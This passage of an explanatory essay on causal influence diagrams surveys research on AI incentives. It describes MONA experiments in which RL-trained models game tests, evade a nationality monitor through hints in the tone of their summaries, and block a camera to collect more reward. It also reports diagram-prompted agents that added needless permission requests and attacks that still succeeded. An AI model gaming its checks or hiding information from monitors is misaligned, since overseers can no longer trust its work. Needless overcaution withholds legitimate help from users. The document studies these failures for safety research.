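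An IDP relies on the inference that an agent who accepts one offer would also accept any larger one. In this example, the inference fails when the offer rises from nothing to a small payment, but it holds from one payment to a larger one, because a tenant who accepts €20 also accepts €30. Gneezy and Rustichini's results follow the same pattern, with higher payments never doing significantly worse than lower ones.

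More generally, suppose an offer of $\delta$ leaves the tenant with goodwill worth $g(\delta)$. The tenant then values 20°C at

$$R+\delta+g(\delta),$$

where $R$ is the value without payment or goodwill. The inference holds as long as this total never falls when the offer rises, which means that each extra euro destroys at most a euro of goodwill. Otherwise, a tenant might accept €10 as a friendly gesture but refuse €20 as an attempt to buy them. The landlord would conclude from the first answer that the threshold was at most €10 and from the second that it was above €20, and no threshold fits both.

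Crowding out may also continue after the payments stop. Gneezy and Rustichini describe a 1971 experiment in which the psychologist Edward Deci let students play with a puzzle in three sessions. He paid one group for solutions in the second session only. In the third, when nobody was paid, this group spent less time on the puzzle than the group he had never paid. If payments change a tenant in this way, a landlord who pays for one winter and then stops may no longer get the cooler flat as a favour.

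This would undermine Reddi and Brunskill's argument for reordering offers, because a request for a favour might work only before the first payment.

It can therefore make sense to ask first. Say the landlord knows that €20 would work, and thinks there is a probability $p$ that the tenant would keep the flat cool for nothing. If the tenant agrees, asking saves her €20 in each of the $h$ months. If the tenant refuses, she loses €20 once, because she pays €100 that month instead of €80. Asking first is better on average when

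$$p>\frac{1}{h+1}.$$

For a ten-month tenancy, a chance of about 9% is enough. This assumes that an unsuccessful request doesn't make the tenant harder to pay later.

### Offers to language models

A user can write an offer into a language model's prompt, such as a promise of a tip for a good answer. This may not be an offer in the IDP's sense, because the model can't collect the tip and the user usually has no way to pay it. That problem matters more here than crowding out.

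Su sets three conditions for an offer to an AI agent to count as an incentive. The principal must control a definite quantity that the agent can observe before acting, the quantity must depend on checked results, and it must change either the agent's options or its payoffs. A promised tip normally fails all three. It can still affect the output because models are sensitive to wording, and Su cites earlier work in which emotional language had an effect. However, the tip's effect has no guaranteed size or direction, and it disappears when the conversation ends unless the system stores the promise in its memory.

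Su compared promises with real resources in 240 runs of two language models on 60 personal-assistant tasks with checkable results. Prompts that described incentives had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded (*p* = 0.62). In other runs, a policy gave the models more computing resources when the task called for them. This raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

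The extra resources made the system more reliable but less cost-effective. For each unit of cost, the original setting produced 0.6 successes and the richer one produced 1/4.8, or about 0.21. By this measure, the extra spending would be worthwhile only on tasks that the system otherwise completed less than about 21% of the time.

The result for the prompts doesn't rule out a small effect. The result for resources is weaker evidence about incentives than it may seem, because a system with more time to think will often do better whether or not it is trying to earn that time. To show a response to an incentive, an experiment would have to vary what the system can earn later while keeping its current resources the same. Su simulates long relationships in which good performance earns future resources, but the simulated agents respond to incentives because Su programmed them to.

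In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a training program scores what a model does and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works even if the model has no information about the reward and doesn't have it as a goal. Training is therefore more like changing how much warmth a tenant wants than like paying the tenant to live in a cool flat. An IDP can't represent this change, because its thresholds don't depend on past payments. A CID can still be useful, with the training reward as the utility, because it shows which behaviour the training would reinforce.

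### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this use of the diagrams in *MONA*. They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system takes several actions that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. For example, it might interfere with a test and later benefit from the interference.

Ordinary RL reinforces an action partly for the rewards that come after it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reinforces it only for

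$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The training is as short-sighted as the myopic tenant, but the overseer looks ahead. A MONA system can therefore learn to follow a long plan, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In the CID for ordinary RL, paths lead from the current action through later states to later rewards, so the system has instrumental control incentives on all those states and rewards. In the CID for MONA, which is related to the path-specific objectives described earlier, later rewards aren't part of the current action's objective. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentives. They also note that the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of MONA, with approval as its only reward.

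They trained systems with both methods on three tasks, using exactly the same rewards for each step, so that only the training horizon differed.

*Writing tests and code.* A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, even if they covered only easy cases, and another if its program passed them. For example, if every test for a palindrome checker uses a palindrome, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer and then a program that exploited this. It scored well in training but badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better programs. This pattern appeared across ten training runs of each method.

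In a loan task, the same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model had a strong incentive to cheat.

With ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it wrote favourably of a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, to English, it warned that there was very little disposable income. Across the dataset, changing the nationalities greatly reduced this model's score but had no effect on the MONA model's. The MONA model did about as well as a model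 can without using nationality.

The monitor may have had little effect on the hinting. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hinted at nationality instead of stating it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before they trained it.

In a simple grid world, a simulated agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box entering the hole. The agent could push both boxes in if it first blocked the camera with one of them. The reward for a second box covered the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so an agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. A MONA agent with perfect approval scores pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

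Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval scores. Fully myopic agents behaved as intended less consistently, and agents sometimes had to plan a little further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, some planning horizon was still long enough for the task but too short for the trick. However, they had calculated the original approval scores from a policy that already did what they wanted, and real overseers seldom have such a policy.

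### What MONA gives up

On both language tasks, MONA scored lower than ordinary RL on the reward it trained on. The designers lost nothing by this, because ordinary RL's extra reward came from weak tests and from nationality. They do lose when the overseer fails to recognise a good plan. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such moves difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring.

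The approval must also be independent of what actually happens. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a second copy of the model, which was no longer being trained, and scoring its decision. The first model then learned to hint at nationality to the second. In a CID, this kind of approval restores a path from the summary through the later decision to the reward, so the diagram would predict that the hints return.

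MONA doesn't stop hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A system trained with MONA also still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for example by making a bad plan sound good to a human judge. The trained system might also follow a harmful long-term plan that this training never rewarded, perhaps because of something it learned earlier, and a CID of the training objective can't rule this out.

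### Agents that draw their own diagrams

One can also ask an AI system to draw a CID before it acts, instead of using a CID to design its training. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives a task and functions for adding nodes and arrows. The model builds a diagram of its possible actions, its objectives and relevant outside factors. A program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts, then turns it into text and puts it in the prompt. At each step, the model has to consider the likely consequences of its action, and it can update the diagram if it learns something new.

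The largest of the three tests covers 4,050 cases in which an agent faces harmful code, such as a script that deletes sensitive files. It compares the diagrams with an ordinary prompt and with one that tells the agent to put safety first.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary prompt | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, with diagram | Successful attacks, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 42% |
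| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 52% |

The diagrams helped every model, but between a third and a half of the attacks still succeeded. On a test of phone tasks, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of the risky requests when they used the diagrams. The gain was smaller on a third test, AgentHarm, which includes openly harmful requests.

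The extra caution lowered success rates on harmless phone tasks by up to 14%, mainly because some agents asked the user's permission before reading a text message, even when the user had just told them to look up something in it.

These results concern the diagram as a way to organise a model's reasoning. They provide little evidence about whether CIDs predict behaviour correctly, because the model draws the diagram itself and is prompted to act safely. The automatic check can detect a loop but not an arrow that points the wrong way. Any risk the model overlooks when drawing the diagram will be missing from it, at least until the model notices the risk while working.

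### Who decides what the goal is?

In all these uses of CIDs, someone has to specify the agent's utility. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They focus on a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, who use CIDs to assess how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it maximises some utility. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to cheese would score high for wanting cheese, and one that wanders at random would score low.

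Rajcic and Søgaard object that the score depends on how the analyst describes the situation. If a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns, random movement is as good a way to reach the hole as any other. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the hole then depends on the model. They also ask what a mouse that runs to the cheese wants. The same run through the maze could fit wanting this piece or any piece, wanting to eat it now or later, or wanting to stop being hungry.

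A third objection is that other agents complicate the analysis. If two mice compete for the cheese, the analyst needs a multi-agent diagram, and the calculations can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Inspecting an AI system's parameters may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its parameters. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of parameters can serve the same goal. The experiment covered only simple networks and classifiers that used raw parameters, so other methods might still succeed. They recommend observing how agents behave in realistic simulations.

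People who use CIDs can best respond by accepting much of this criticism and claiming less. A CID shows what would follow if a system maximised a certain utility, and an experiment can then check that prediction. The diagram doesn't have to reveal the system's real goals. In the black-hole example, every policy is optimal, so the diagram contains no incentives, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to such measures as useful tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

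Researchers can also separate a lack of motivation from a lack of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a language model can do in controlled conditions and then calculate the best performance that these abilities allow. If the model performs worse than this on a full task, it isn't using all its abilities towards the goal. In principle, this would keep an analyst from mistaking an agent's inability to pursue a goal for indifference to it.

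Designers also choose the training reward, so they don't need to infer it. In the MONA experiments, the model and the step-by-step rewards stayed the same, and removing later rewards from the objective also removed the behaviour that the diagram linked to those later rewards. Nobody had to agree on the model's goals for this to work. The result is weaker support for predictions about how a trained system will behave in new circumstances, because several goals may fit everything the system has done so far.

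An analyst can sometimes tell such goals apart by changing the environment. For example, a landlord who sees that her tenant keeps the flat at 23°C can't tell whether the tenant wants a warm flat or just wants to be warm, because either goal would lead to the same thermostat setting. If she provides an electric blanket and the tenant turns the heating down, the tenant probably just wants to be warm, and she may not need to pay for a cooler flat.
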